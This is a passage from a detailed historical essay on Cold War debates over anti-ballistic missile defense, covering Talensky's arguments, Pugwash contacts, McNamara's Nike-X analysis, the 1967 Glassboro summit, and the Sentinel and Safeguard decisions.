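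Talensky argued that a country that did not mean to attack anyone would become safer by building a missile defense alongside its offensive missiles, because an aggressor would have less hope of success. Only a country unwilling to give up an aggressive policy would object, he wrote. He also argued that a defense would work whatever the other side intended, while a state that relied only on the threat of retaliation depended for its security on "the good will and designs of the other side," which he called a highly subjective and indefinite factor.

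His argument is sound for a peaceful country that faces a much stronger one. Suppose the weaker country has 100 missiles and its rival has 1,000, each with one warhead that has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. If the rival fires 300 missiles, three at each target, about three of the weaker country's missiles survive. With 150 perfect interceptors, the weaker country could guard 50 of its missiles against all three warheads aimed at each, and about 51 would survive. If the rival fired all 1,000 missiles, ten at each target, the interceptors could still save 15.

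This defense gives the weaker country no reason to strike first. If that country fired its 100 missiles, it would destroy about 70 of its rival's and leave 930. The rival would retaliate with those, the interceptors would stop 150, and 780 would arrive. The defense improves crisis stability because it protects the weaker country's ability to retaliate without threatening the stronger country's. The Soviet Union was in roughly this weaker position in the early 1960s.

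The result changes when the two sides are nearly equal. In the earlier example of two countries with 1,000 missiles each, the same number of interceptors cut the victim's retaliation from 300 warheads to 150, which made a first strike more tempting. As the Soviet Union built more missiles during the 1960s, it moved from the case that supports Talensky's argument toward the one that supports the American argument.

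What the interceptors protect also matters. The weaker country in the example gains because it defends its missiles, a kind of defense that American writers such as Schelling had already approved of. The Soviet Union chose to defend Moscow, which might have given leaders time to order retaliation but did little to protect most of the missiles they would have used.

Talensky's point about good will has a deeper weakness, which is that it applies to both sides. If Soviet defenses worked, Americans would lose their power to retaliate and would have to depend on Soviet good will. Talensky assumed that everyone could tell which country was peaceful, but American planners had no direct view of Soviet intentions, and they could read Sokolovsky's passage about destroying nuclear weapons at their bases. If the defenses worked poorly, Americans might still add missiles as a precaution, and the Soviet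 Union would have paid for a defense without becoming safer.

Talensky knew that a weaker force could also be protected by moving its missiles around. In 1962 he told Western scientists that people in the Soviet Union had taken this American idea very seriously. Mobile missiles give a peaceful country much of what he wanted from defense without reducing its rival's ability to retaliate.

### Pugwash and the Doty group

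Talensky made that remark at one of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from the two blocs had met since 1957 to discuss nuclear dangers. Donald Brennan, who later coined the acronym MAD, recorded it in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963). He found that most of the Soviet participants who read English did not know the Western literature on strategy. Talensky read no English, so Brennan concluded that someone in Moscow was translating this literature or discussing it with him.

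The conversations were often frustrating. Brennan described locks that would stop an officer in the field from firing a nuclear weapon without a code from headquarters. Talensky replied that someone clever in the division would find a way around the lock. The physicist Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on fusion power, studied a sketch of the idea for about half a minute and said that the headquarters would become a very attractive target. Brennan had never before heard a Soviet participant address such a problem on its merits. Soviet delegates had also helped plan an international journal on arms control, but in 1962 they announced that they could not distribute a Russian edition freely at home.

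In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, two American scientists, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued that ABM systems would intensify the arms race. That same month William Foster, who had led the American delegation at Geneva in 1958 and now directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made a similar case over lunch to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, saying that both countries could give up large ABM systems, which he expected to cost at least 15 to 20 billion dollars. The Soviet attitude at the time, as Nazarkin (2021) sums it up, was that "defense is moral and offense is immoral."

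A smaller group allowed longer discussion. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, with money from the Ford Foundation. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured the academy's cooperation. The group first met off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*. It later met at the Soviet Academy's headquarters, the physicist Richard Garwin recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. By December 1967 the American members included Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor who also advised the White House, according to a record published with State Department documents.

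In the 1964 conversations, the Americans argued that a determined enemy could defeat any ABM system and would build more weapons to do so. They proposed a treaty to limit such systems, according to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*. At the study group's June meeting, the Soviet delegates answered that their government was firmly committed to ABM defense and that "the defense can catch up with the offense." Talensky's article appeared four months later.

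Some Soviet scientists were less sure. Rani's case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which draws on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, reports that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply skeptical of the American case in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. The evidence comes from two American scientists who met him before and after the change. They had been trying to persuade him, so they may have heard more agreement than he meant to give. Whether or not they were right about him, Soviet policy did not change for several years.

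### Understanding without agreement

By the time of the Glassboro summit, Soviet experts had been hearing the American argument for more than three years. Cleveland told the NATO council in March 1967 that they had understood it "well enough to publish rebuttals." He did not name any, but Talensky's article fits his description.

Soviet officers could also reason about missile defense as Americans did when the defenses were American. General Baryshev wrote in 1963 that Soviet missiles could carry decoys to get through any defense the West might build, and that later warheads would be able to maneuver. He did not mention that American missiles could do the same. Another general, Vladimir Tolubko, wrote that "any action gives rise to counteraction" to explain why offensive missiles had led to defenses, but he did not consider what the defenses would lead to.

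Cleveland's briefing also shows that the American government did not fully accept the theory of crisis stability. He told the allies that if both sides built ABM systems, neither should feel tempted to strike first, because no foreseeable defense could spare the attacker terrible damage, even after a successful surprise attack. He also thought the risk of war by miscalculation would probably not increase. He objected mainly that each side would spend tens of billions of dollars to end up in the same stalemate, with more tension between East and West. A Soviet general who denied that missile defense made war more likely was therefore saying nearly the same thing American officials were telling their own allies. The two governments disagreed more clearly about whether defenses were worth an arms race.

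Some senior Soviet officers accepted mutual vulnerability as a fact but still wanted defenses. In late 1966 Marshal Matvei Zakharov, by then chief of the General Staff, told the American attaché that the Soviet Union was deploying ABMs but an enemy could overcome them to some extent. Since neither country could fully protect itself, he said, neither could seriously consider attacking the other. General Pavel Batov, a former deputy minister of defense, said in January 1967 that no system gave complete protection, but ABMs would make the enemy's task harder and guarantee that part of the Soviet retaliatory force survived. Wohlstetter had made much the same argument for protecting bombers.

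Batov also said that the high command was unanimous. Officers may have agreed that the country needed an ABM system but disagreed about how well it would work, as the quarrel between Biryuzov and Krylov suggests. Civilian doubts came into the open in 1967, when a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs at a Pugwash conference and a Soviet military official argued against them. Their disagreement attracted the attention of political leaders.

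### What military writing can show

Published articles are a poor guide to what Soviet leaders privately believed. The articles were meant to impress Americans and reassure Soviet citizens, and the missile forces and the PVO also used them in their rivalry with each other. The CIA warned that public statements probably exaggerated Soviet abilities. Wolfe found it hard to separate propaganda from serious judgment in anything Soviet officers wrote about ABMs.

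The Ministry of Defense also published a top-secret edition of its journal *Military Thought* for generals down to army commander, which the CIA obtained and translated. Colonel General Podgornyy (1962) wrote there about antimissile defense, as did two colonels, Savko and Maksimov (1962), in *The Organization of Antimissile Defense*. In the same month the CIA circulated the colonels' article, a Colonel N. Maksimov, probably the same man, told readers of a popular weekly that it was outdated to call ballistic missiles "absolute weapons." The secret articles are evidence that the public interest in missile defense was not only meant to impress foreigners, because the ministry had no need to deceive its own commanders about a subject it wanted them to plan for.

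But even secret military writing shows only what officers thought. Party leaders decided how much to spend, and *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the heads of the arms industry often had more influence than the General Staff over which weapons the country built. What the leaders paid for is better evidence of their views. Batov said that the high command had recommended an ABM system three or four years before 1967, and the party and government let construction go ahead around Moscow. They did not build a nationwide defense, which Cleveland thought would cost at least $20 billion. These choices are consistent with leaders who considered defense legitimate and worth some money but doubted that it could work on a large scale.

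In January 1967 the American attaché asked Chernyshev whether the two governments might agree to limit ABMs. Chernyshev thought it unlikely, because deployment was already well advanced and the military had a duty to defend the country. He said that perhaps "the political people" could reach some agreement, but he did not think so.

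## McNamara's argument and Kosygin's answer, December 1966 to August 1967

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the officers who head the American armed services, also wanted a missile defense. In 1966 they asked Johnson to start building Nike-X, a system that would thinly cover the whole continental United States and give extra protection to 25 large cities. Congress had voted about $168 million that McNamara had not requested to prepare for production.

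Nike-X had two kinds of interceptor. Spartan would attack warheads more than 400 nautical miles away, above the atmosphere. Sprint could climb 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so it could wait until air resistance had separated the light decoys from the heavy warheads. New radars could follow many objects at once because they steered their beams electronically instead of turning the whole antenna. The system was far from ready, according to the December 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. Sprint had fully succeeded in only one of its first six tests, and Spartan was still being designed.

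### The meeting in Austin

On 6 December 1966 Johnson met McNamara, Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance and the Joint Chiefs in Austin, Texas. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives, according to the State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966). He said that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet response, and that any response would cost the Soviet Union a great deal. He also thought a defense would show that the United States was not "first-strike minded," which is close to Talensky's claim that defenses suit a peaceful country. But he also complained that the Soviet buildup could reduce America's "first-strike capability," a remark that would have alarmed Soviet planners.

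McNamara answered that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not respond. Censors removed his reasons from the official print, but *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), another copy of the minutes, includes them. If the United States built Nike-X and then struck first, he said, the Soviet Union would lose 70 million people and the United States only 15 million. He argued that Soviet leaders could not accept this and would add missiles, and that the United States would then have to expand both its defenses and its offensive forces. After two decades, each side would have spent $30 to $40 billion and be no better off.

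General John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, unintentionally strengthened McNamara's case later in the meeting. While asking for a new missile, he said that $2.5 million spent on offense could make the Soviet Union spend $80 million on defense. McNamara replied that he and Vance had been making the same point about ABMs.

McNamara's best evidence that defenses provoke a response was what the United States had done. It had spent about $1.2 billion on decoys and other ways of getting through Soviet defenses, and it was developing missiles with several warheads partly for the same purpose. "We have over-reacted," he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But this showed only how Americans behaved. McNamara assumed that Soviet planners had the same requirement for a retaliatory force, yet a month later he said that they had an irrational bias toward defense. He therefore needed some reason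 to think that they would respond rationally to American defenses. He cited an Air Force study and an intelligence estimate, which the State Department's editors could not identify. In early 1967 the Chiefs still doubted that Soviet missile plans depended so directly on what the United States did about ABMs.

### American deaths with and without a defense

In his memorandum, McNamara estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976. He compared the 25-city defense the Chiefs wanted with a heavier one for 50 cities. For both, he assumed better defenses against bombers and more fallout shelters.

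| American deaths, in millions | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first, Soviet Union retaliates |
|---|---:|---:|
| No missile defense | 100 | 80 |
| 25-city defense, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 |
| 25-city defense, after Soviet response | 90 | 75 |
| 50-city defense, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 |
| 50-city defense, after Soviet response | 75 | 70 |

If the Soviet Union strikes first and the United States has no missile defense, 100 million Americans die. With the 25-city defense, 15 million die if Nike-X works and the Soviet Union has not responded to it, so the defense saves 85 million people. McNamara then supposed that the Soviet Union would respond by adding 200 mobile missiles, which would raise the deaths to 90 million. That would eliminate 75 million of the 85 million lives saved, or about 88 percent, leaving 10 million people saved for an investment of $9.9 billion.

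McNamara expected the Soviet Union to build those 200 missiles because of the figures in the last column. Without an American defense, Soviet retaliation could kill 80 million people. The 25-city defense would cut that to 15 million, and a Soviet leader might no longer trust the threat of retaliation to deter an American attack. The extra missiles could bring the toll back up to 75 million.

McNamara concluded that Nike-X would not reduce the damage from a Soviet attack "in any meaningful sense." That is hard to accept given his own figures. A $9.9 billion defense would save 10 million people, at about $1,000 each, and the 50-city defense would save 25 million for $19.4 billion. His better argument was that the spending would keep growing. He expected the final costs to be 50 to 100 percent higher, and thought that people in unprotected cities would demand protection until the total reached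 about $40 billion over ten years.

The estimates also assumed that Nike-X would work well. If it did not, Americans would face 200 more Soviet missiles without the protection they expected, and could be worse off than if they had built no defense. The estimates left out deaths from firestorms and disease, and McNamara warned that small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack could greatly change the results.

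### Was offense cheaper?

The same memorandum estimated the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender must spend to cancel one dollar of the attacker's spending. McNamara based it on one possible Soviet response, mobile missiles on land. The ratio depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill in retaliation to deter an attack:

| American deaths the Soviet Union needs to threaten | American spending to cancel $1 of Soviet spending |
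|---:|---:|
| 22 million | $4.00 |
| 33 million | $2.00 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $0.80 |
| 66 million | $0.60 |

Mobile missiles were therefore cheaper than the defense only if the Soviet Union was content to threaten fewer than 44 million deaths. In Austin, McNamara said that it would want to restore its ability to kill something like 80 million. By his own table, doing so with mobile missiles would have cost the Soviet Union more than the defense cost the United States. In an earlier draft of the memorandum, which the Defense Department dated 2 December, McNamara wrote that the Soviet Union could put MIRVs and decoys on its largest missiles for a fraction of the cost of Nike-X. But he claimed only that this would largely neutralize the defense in a Soviet first strike, and the Soviet deterrent was meant for retaliation.

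So McNamara's argument depended less on the low cost of missiles than on his belief that Soviet leaders would pay whatever it cost to keep their ability to retaliate. He made this point in the memorandum, writing that they could offset the defense if they were "determined to maintain their deterrent." Kosygin had heard only the simpler claim that offense was cheaper than defense, and he was insulted by it.

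### Money for a defense and an offer of talks

In the draft of 2 December, McNamara had recommended against deploying Nike-X for any purpose. In Austin, Johnson asked several times for a middle course, and McNamara offered a limited system as a fallback. In his later draft, he recommended this "light" system, which would cost about $4 billion. It would protect some Minuteman missiles and guard against accidental launches, nuclear blackmail and a small Chinese attack. He estimated that it would cut American deaths in an attack by 75 Chinese missiles from 10 million to 1 million. He also asked for authority to negotiate ABM limits with Moscow.

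On 4 January 1967 Johnson put the question to a group that included his science adviser, Donald Hornig, and Hornig's three predecessors. The White House notes, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), show that all four opposed defending cities against the Soviet Union. George Kistiakowsky, who had advised Eisenhower, said that building such a defense amounted to preparing for nuclear war and would destroy all hope of arms control. Jerome Wiesner, who had advised Kennedy, thought that ABMs on both sides would increase deaths, because each country would build more missiles than it needed to overcome the other's defense. Herbert York, who had directed research at the Pentagon, conceded that a defense would save lives if it were the last move in the arms race, but said that it would not be.

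They were less united on the light system. Hornig was willing to support one if it would help negotiations, while York wanted to do nothing for the time being. Kistiakowsky opposed it but suggested that Johnson might budget for some items that took a long time to produce, to strengthen his negotiating position with Moscow. McNamara called the decision on a light system "marginal" and warned that it would be nearly impossible to stop once started.

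Johnson's policy came close to Kistiakowsky's suggestion. McNamara had told him on 23 December that the new defense budget included money for the "anti-missile missile," but Johnson did not yet order full deployment. On 21 January he wrote to Kosygin to propose talks that would "curb the strategic arms race," according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Three days later, a newspaper commentary, The Press' *Missiles Accord?* (1967), explained that he wanted to know the result of this proposal before deciding on a defense. The compromise preserved the Chiefs' program while Johnson tried the scientists' alternative. It also implied a threat, because the United States could deploy the defense if the Soviet Union refused to talk.

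### Kosygin in London

When Kosygin arrived in London in February, he had apparently not decided how to answer Johnson, Western diplomats told Anderson in Moscow. When George Brown asked him to consider stopping ABMs "before things went too far," Kosygin said the Soviet Union had not made a final decision. He then attacked the American position as "obscurantism and misanthropy," and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way."

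McNamara had expected Americans to raise this objection. In the 2 December draft he warned that a decision against Nike-X would appear to the American public "to place dollars before lives." He cited the low cost of missiles because he thought it meant an attacker would always overcome a defense, but Kosygin took the argument as a preference for killing people over protecting them because it cost less. Brown tried to correct him, saying that Britain cared about stopping the arms race, not about finding the cheapest weapon.

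Kosygin asked which was more conducive to peace, a country that relied on offensive systems or one that relied on defensive systems. He answered that a country that built ABMs and did not develop its offensive weapons was concerned with defense. The Soviet Union did not fit that description, because it was building ABMs and developing its offensive weapons too. American intelligence expected it to have between 800 and 1,100 ICBMs by mid-1971.

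Kosygin's argument about money was better. He said that if the great powers stopped building ABMs, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons. Wilson replied that Britain would not, but the superpowers' spending mattered far more, and a limit on defenses alone could have left both of them with more to spend on missiles. Kosygin said he wanted a program for giving up all nuclear weapons instead. He also complained that the Americans and the British had raised the question without considering "a whole series of circumstances," which he did not name.

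These words reached Washington indirectly. A British embassy official let Seymour Weiss of the State Department take notes from the British record but would not leave a copy. Weiss's notes survive in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). They are reliable enough for the general argument, which Kosygin repeated at Glassboro, but less reliable for the exact wording. Foy Kohler, a former ambassador to Moscow, thought the conversation gave the best insight yet into how Soviet leaders saw the subject.

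On 27 February Kosygin told Johnson that his government was prepared to continue exchanging views. An American newspaper editorial, *Kosygin Opens a Door*, welcomed his willingness to discuss limits on "offensive and defensive nuclear missiles" as an advance on his earlier statements. Three months later the two governments still had no date for talks.

### The lunch at Glassboro

The summit was arranged so hastily that the White House announced the location only the evening before. Kosygin had come to the United Nations in New York after Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan earlier that month. The Soviet Union armed the Arab governments and supplied North Vietnam, which was at war with the United States.

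On the morning of 23 June, Johnson asked Kosygin in private to agree to talks on ABMs. Before McNamara had said anything, Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the greater cause of tension.

At lunch Johnson asked McNamara to explain his views, and one of the president's secretaries took notes for the *President Lyndon B. Johnson Daily Diary* (1967). McNamara said that the United States had to react to Soviet weapons. Kosygin answered that the Soviet Union reacted to American ones, "so that's an agreed point." McNamara called this cycle an "insane road" for both countries. The notes have gaps because an aide, worried that the note-taking might make the Russians nervous, closed the dining-room door. The secretary resumed ten minutes later from the back stairs but missed part of the conversation because of noise from the kitchen.

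By then McNamara denied that he wanted to limit only defensive weapons, or that the question was which kind of weapon cost less. He said that the growth of offensive forces was a great danger to both countries, and that each side would respond to the other's defenses. Kosygin asked whether he had been wrong to think otherwise, and McNamara told him, "Very wrong." But when Kosygin asked whether McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper, McNamara admitted that he had.

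Read adds the most important part of Kosygin's reply, in which he asked what mankind would gain by banning ABMs while continuing to develop other weapons, and said he would agree with McNamara if they considered offensive and defensive arms together. (In Read's paper the other weapons are "defensive," which must be a slip for "offensive.") That afternoon Johnson assured him again that the United States meant both kinds. Kosygin said he was still shocked by the speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper.

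The two men agreed at this lunch that each country armed in reaction to the other. As far as the notes show, McNamara's argument was about the arms race. Neither account records him explaining how a country with a missile defense could be tempted to strike first, although he may have done so in parts of the conversation that the accounts leave out. Kosygin therefore may not have rejected the theory of crisis stability at Glassboro, because it is not clear that anyone explained it to him there.

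McNamara gave the talk on 23 June, though some accounts date it to the second day. The diary entry, written as the talk took place, gives the 23 June date, and Read and Time's *Foreign Relations* also place the talk at the first lunch. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the full record of the second lunch, includes no presentation by McNamara. A photo caption in the National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes Kosygin listening to McNamara over lunch on 25 June. The photograph may well be from that day, but the two lunches are easy to confuse because the delegations ate together in the same dining room on both days, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

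### Vietnam, the Middle East and the budget

On 25 June Johnson tried to get Kosygin to set a date for talks. He said he had held back on a full ABM system to give talks a chance, and asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin objected that the Americans wanted to discuss only defensive systems, and Johnson repeated that offensive weapons were included. Read's later summary describes Kosygin as objecting to discussing "weapons systems only," which makes it sound as if he wanted to bring in politics. The full record shows that he was still asking for offensive weapons to be included.

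Kosygin then said he would return from Moscow with a team of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but that he saw little chance of success while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. After lunch he said the two governments should discuss those conflicts first. He asked how the United States could cut its military budget while it was spending more than $20 billion on Vietnam alone.

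He also had his own reasons to want savings. He told Johnson that he was about to present a three-year budget and was under great pressure to spend more on construction and development. He said that people asked him for money and left feeling that he had not understood them.

### Dobrynin's explanation

Six weeks later Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, asked Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, why Kosygin still thought the Americans wanted to limit only ABMs. Thompson reported in a letter to Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 4 August that Dobrynin thought there was probably some misunderstanding and partly blamed the lunch (National Security Archive, 1967). Speaking personally, and asking not to be quoted, Dobrynin said that Johnson should have had McNamara speak to Kosygin in private. He thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more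 convincing when he and Dobrynin talked privately. Thompson added that the lunch had ended before McNamara could finish.

A better setting might have helped but probably would not have been enough. McNamara said plainly at lunch that he wanted limits on both kinds of weapons, and Johnson repeated this that afternoon and two days later. Kosygin had already made his main objection in London, four months before the lunch.

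Dobrynin's remarks about Moscow are more useful. He said that a diplomat had trouble arguing for an agreement because its opponents could raise technical points that he was unable to dispute. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military and concluded that there had been an extended debate inside the government. The evidence for that debate is only a cautious diplomat's hint and Thompson's interpretation of it, and Dobrynin may also have wanted to keep American hopes alive. But his account fits Kosygin's earlier statement to the British that he had made no final decision.

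### Why Kosygin did not agree to a date

Kosygin probably meant what he said about defense. He made the same argument privately to the British and the Americans over several months, and his anger at the talk of cheap weapons does not look like a negotiating trick. But his beliefs only partly explain why the talks did not start. He disliked the cost of ABMs, and he told McNamara that he would consider limits, and so possibly giving up defenses, if they covered offensive weapons as well.

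Kosygin had good reason to make that demand. According to the 2 December draft, the United States would have 1,566 missile warheads by mid-1967 and the Soviet Union between 545 and 617. McNamara expected the American lead to be more than four to one by 1976. An agreement on ABMs alone would have left that lead in place and stopped work on defenses that the Soviet Union had started to deploy first. The Americans accepted the demand, at least in principle, before Kosygin left Glassboro, but he still did not name a date, so the demand was not the only obstacle.

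Including offensive weapons would not have solved the whole problem for Moscow either. Thompson told Dobrynin that the United States was not trying to freeze an advantage, but a freeze at 1967 levels would have done that. American intelligence expected the Soviet ICBM force to roughly double by 1971, so Soviet leaders could get better terms by waiting. This is a plausible motive for delay, though nothing Kosygin said at Glassboro shows that he was thinking about it.

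The best explanation for the delay is that the Soviet government had not made up its mind. In February Kosygin said there was no decision, in June he would not set a date, and in August Dobrynin hinted that officials were still arguing. The U.S. State Department's summary of the period attributes the delay to Soviet insistence on settling Vietnam and the Middle East. Those grievances were real, but they also gave Kosygin a way to postpone talks without admitting that his colleagues disagreed. If they did disagree, his objections at Glassboro were not yet settled Soviet policy, and the government could later agree to talks without Kosygin changing his mind about defense.

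## The San Francisco speech and the Sentinel decision, 1967–1969

Six weeks after Glassboro, McNamara had drafted a speech announcing that the United States would build a missile defense. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Rostow (1967) described the plan as a "thin" system against China. McNamara delivered the speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. By Hensley's (1967) count, he spent about four-fifths of it on the dangers of a Soviet-American race in missile defenses. Hensley wrote that many diplomats heard the speech as a last appeal to Moscow for talks.

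### From assured destruction to the arms race

McNamara began with assured destruction. To guarantee it, he said, American planners had to assume "a worst plausible case" about Soviet forces and intentions. He believed the Soviet Union was not seeking a first-strike capability, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate either way.

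McNamara then explained how such caution had produced too many weapons. In 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but the factories to build many, so the United States built up its Minuteman and Polaris forces as a precaution. He said that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. Soviet planners, who could not read American intentions either, then had to plan for those forces. McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and said that it fueled the arms race. He said that even "realistically potential actions" could provoke a reaction, in a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014).

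A simple example shows how the process works between two countries that only want to deter each other. Suppose each wants 200 missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking warhead has a 40 percent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If both have equal numbers of single-warhead missiles, 60 percent survive, so each needs about 333. Now suppose each plans as if its rival had twice as many missiles as it really has. Each then expects two warheads to be aimed at each of its missiles and 36 percent of them to survive, so it builds about 556, two-thirds more than it needs.

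McNamara had recommended this kind of doubling in December 1962, when he told Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it," and called that money well spent.

McNamara argued against a heavy ABM system essentially as he had at Glassboro, according to *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967). He said a heavy defense would be futile because an enemy could defeat any feasible system by sending more warheads, or dummy warheads, than the system had interceptors.

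### The light system

Near the end of the speech, McNamara announced a defense against the missiles that China might have by the mid-1970s. He said it would be "insane and suicidal" for China to attack, but that its leaders might miscalculate. He concluded that there were "marginal grounds" for thinking a light system prudent. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he insisted that the decision "in no way" made an agreement with Moscow less urgent.

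The two halves of the speech do not flatly contradict each other. The argument that a rich opponent can always overwhelm a defense hardly applies to a poor one with a few crude missiles. McNamara could consistently oppose a defense that would fail against the Soviet Union and build one that might work against China.

McNamara's other arguments are harder to reconcile with the light system. If the threat of retaliation deterred the Soviet Union, it should have deterred China more easily, since China could do much less damage in return. Rostow made this point privately in August, telling Johnson that the Chinese had been extremely cautious in military operations and that there was "no reason for panic." China could also react to an American defense by building more missiles. In the speech, McNamara warned of a "mad momentum," in which, once a weapon works, there is pressure to buy far more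 of it than is prudent. He admitted that the light system, which the Pentagon soon named Sentinel, would create pressure for a heavy one, but said that "we must resist that temptation firmly."

### Pressure on Johnson

The Joint Chiefs and powerful members of Congress had been pressing for a defense against the Soviet Union long before the speech. Time reported that Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan were among the Republicans who favored a heavy system, and the 1968 presidential election was a year away. The columnist James Reston called the light system an "anti-Republican" missile. Senator Jacob Javits, a Republican, quoted the joke in a lecture reprinted in the Congressional Record's *ABM* (1967) and admitted that both parties were maneuvering for advantage. But he had found no sign that the big defense contractors had tried to influence the decision.

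Morton Halperin, who had worked under McNamara at the Pentagon, later explained the decision as a compromise. Johnson chose a small system to avoid an open break with either McNamara or the military and its supporters in Congress. In *The Double Game* (2018), the historian James Cameron places the decision in a longer pattern, arguing that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all hid private doubts about the arms race behind public language that Congress and the voters would accept.

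The timing supports them, since McNamara recommended the light system only after Johnson had asked for a middle course in Austin. China's hydrogen bomb test in June 1967 made the Chinese threat easier to present to the public, but the compromise predated the test. So did the hardware, which engineers had designed mainly to counter Soviet missiles. A Defense Science Board task force (1966) had concentrated on defense against the Soviet Union because the Soviet threat would come first.

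The compromise satisfied few people. According to the U.S. State Department, Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff had predicted that opponents would see it as "a foot in the door" and supporters would see it as "a grossly inadequate system." After the speech, Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, hoped it was "not too late." William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, predicted that the thin system would "be thick before long."

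### How Sentinel would work

Sentinel was an area defense, in which each battery covered a large region instead of one city or base. Time described a plan in which five or six large radars along the northern border would detect incoming missiles and pass their paths to smaller radars at about 14 sites across the country. Each site would have both types of interceptor designed for Nike-X. Spartan would attack warheads in space, and Sprint would intercept any that got through, at ranges of up to 25 miles.

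Spartan's nuclear warhead would do most of its damage with X-rays, which could disable an incoming warhead some distance away, so planners thought a few batteries could protect the whole country. Gwertzman reported that Pentagon officials said the system could keep American deaths in a Chinese attack below 1 million, similar to what McNamara had told Johnson. Neither interceptor had yet been tested against a target.

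### Garwin, Bethe and the defenders

In March 1968 Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, a physicist who had just won the Nobel Prize, published the best-known technical criticism of the light system in *Scientific American*. They argued that China could defeat it with cheap countermeasures.

Spartan had to work above the atmosphere, where decoys such as balloons, dummy warheads and chaff (clouds of thin metal strips) are most effective. Suppose 20 Chinese missiles each release one warhead and nine convincing balloons, spread too widely for one explosion to destroy two objects. A battery with 50 Spartans that never missed, and that could reach all 200 objects, would destroy five of the 20 warheads on average. Two neighboring batteries of the same size could raise that to 15, but the remaining five warheads could still destroy several cities unless Sprint stopped them.

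An attacker could also blind the radars by exploding an early warhead high in the atmosphere and sending others behind it. The nuclear explosion strips electrons from the air, and the charged air absorbs and bends radar waves, sometimes for minutes. Explosions of the defender's own interceptors could have the same effect.

Defenders of Sentinel had some good replies. Absorption falls steeply as a radar's frequency rises, so the smaller, higher-frequency radars that guided the interceptors would be affected less than the big ones on the border. China would also have few missiles, and any warhead it used to blind a radar could not be used against a city. Above all, defenders doubted that China's first long-range missiles would carry good decoys. According to Time's *The ABM*, Bethe answered that the American system would probably influence how China deployed its missiles.

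Bethe's answer is stronger for any defense meant to last. Sentinel might have worked against a crude force for a few years, but China did not deploy missiles able to reach the whole United States until the early 1980s. By then China would have had more than a decade to study a system the Americans had described in public.

Others defended missile defense on principle. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1967) objected to a policy that relied on a "historically deceitful enemy" to act rationally. The objection is fair because deterrence can fail, but a missile defense that cannot find the warheads does not solve that problem.

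### From Sentinel to Safeguard

Most Americans paid little attention to Sentinel until the Army chose its sites, many of which were close to large cities. Residents around Boston, Chicago and Seattle protested against having nuclear warheads nearby. In *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, a member of Congress asked why the Army wanted a site at Libertyville, near Chicago, if one farther away would protect the area equally well against China. Critics suspected that the Army wanted sites near cities so that it could later add Sprint missiles and turn the light system into a heavy one.

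Nixon took office in January 1969, and his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, soon halted construction. On 14 March Nixon announced a new plan, Safeguard, which used much the same radars and interceptors but would first protect Minuteman silos in North Dakota and Montana, leaving defense against China as a later aim. Nixon had favored a heavy system 18 months earlier, but he now opposed trying to defend cities against the Soviet Union. He said such a defense would not prevent catastrophic losses. He also gave a new reason, based on crisis stability, that it might look like preparation for an attack that threatened the Soviet deterrent.

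Schelling had approved of defending weapons this way, and Bethe had accepted using Sprint for it, according to Time. But the equipment was poorly suited to the new job. Each site depended on a few expensive radars that were much easier to destroy than the silos, and destroying them would also disable the interceptors. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) opposed both systems. In the Minnesota Historical Society's *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System and Urges Arms Negotiations*, former Vice President Hubert Humphrey warned that Sentinel could "force another round of arms building."

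The debate then turned to whether Minuteman needed protection. George Rathjens, a scientist at MIT, calculated that about a quarter of the missiles would survive a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. Albert Wohlstetter, who supported Safeguard, put the figure at about 5 percent. They disagreed about the strength of the silos, the size of future Soviet warheads and whether Soviet commanders could replace missiles that failed in flight. Even by Wohlstetter's estimate, about 50 Minutemen would survive, and the United States also had submarines and bombers.

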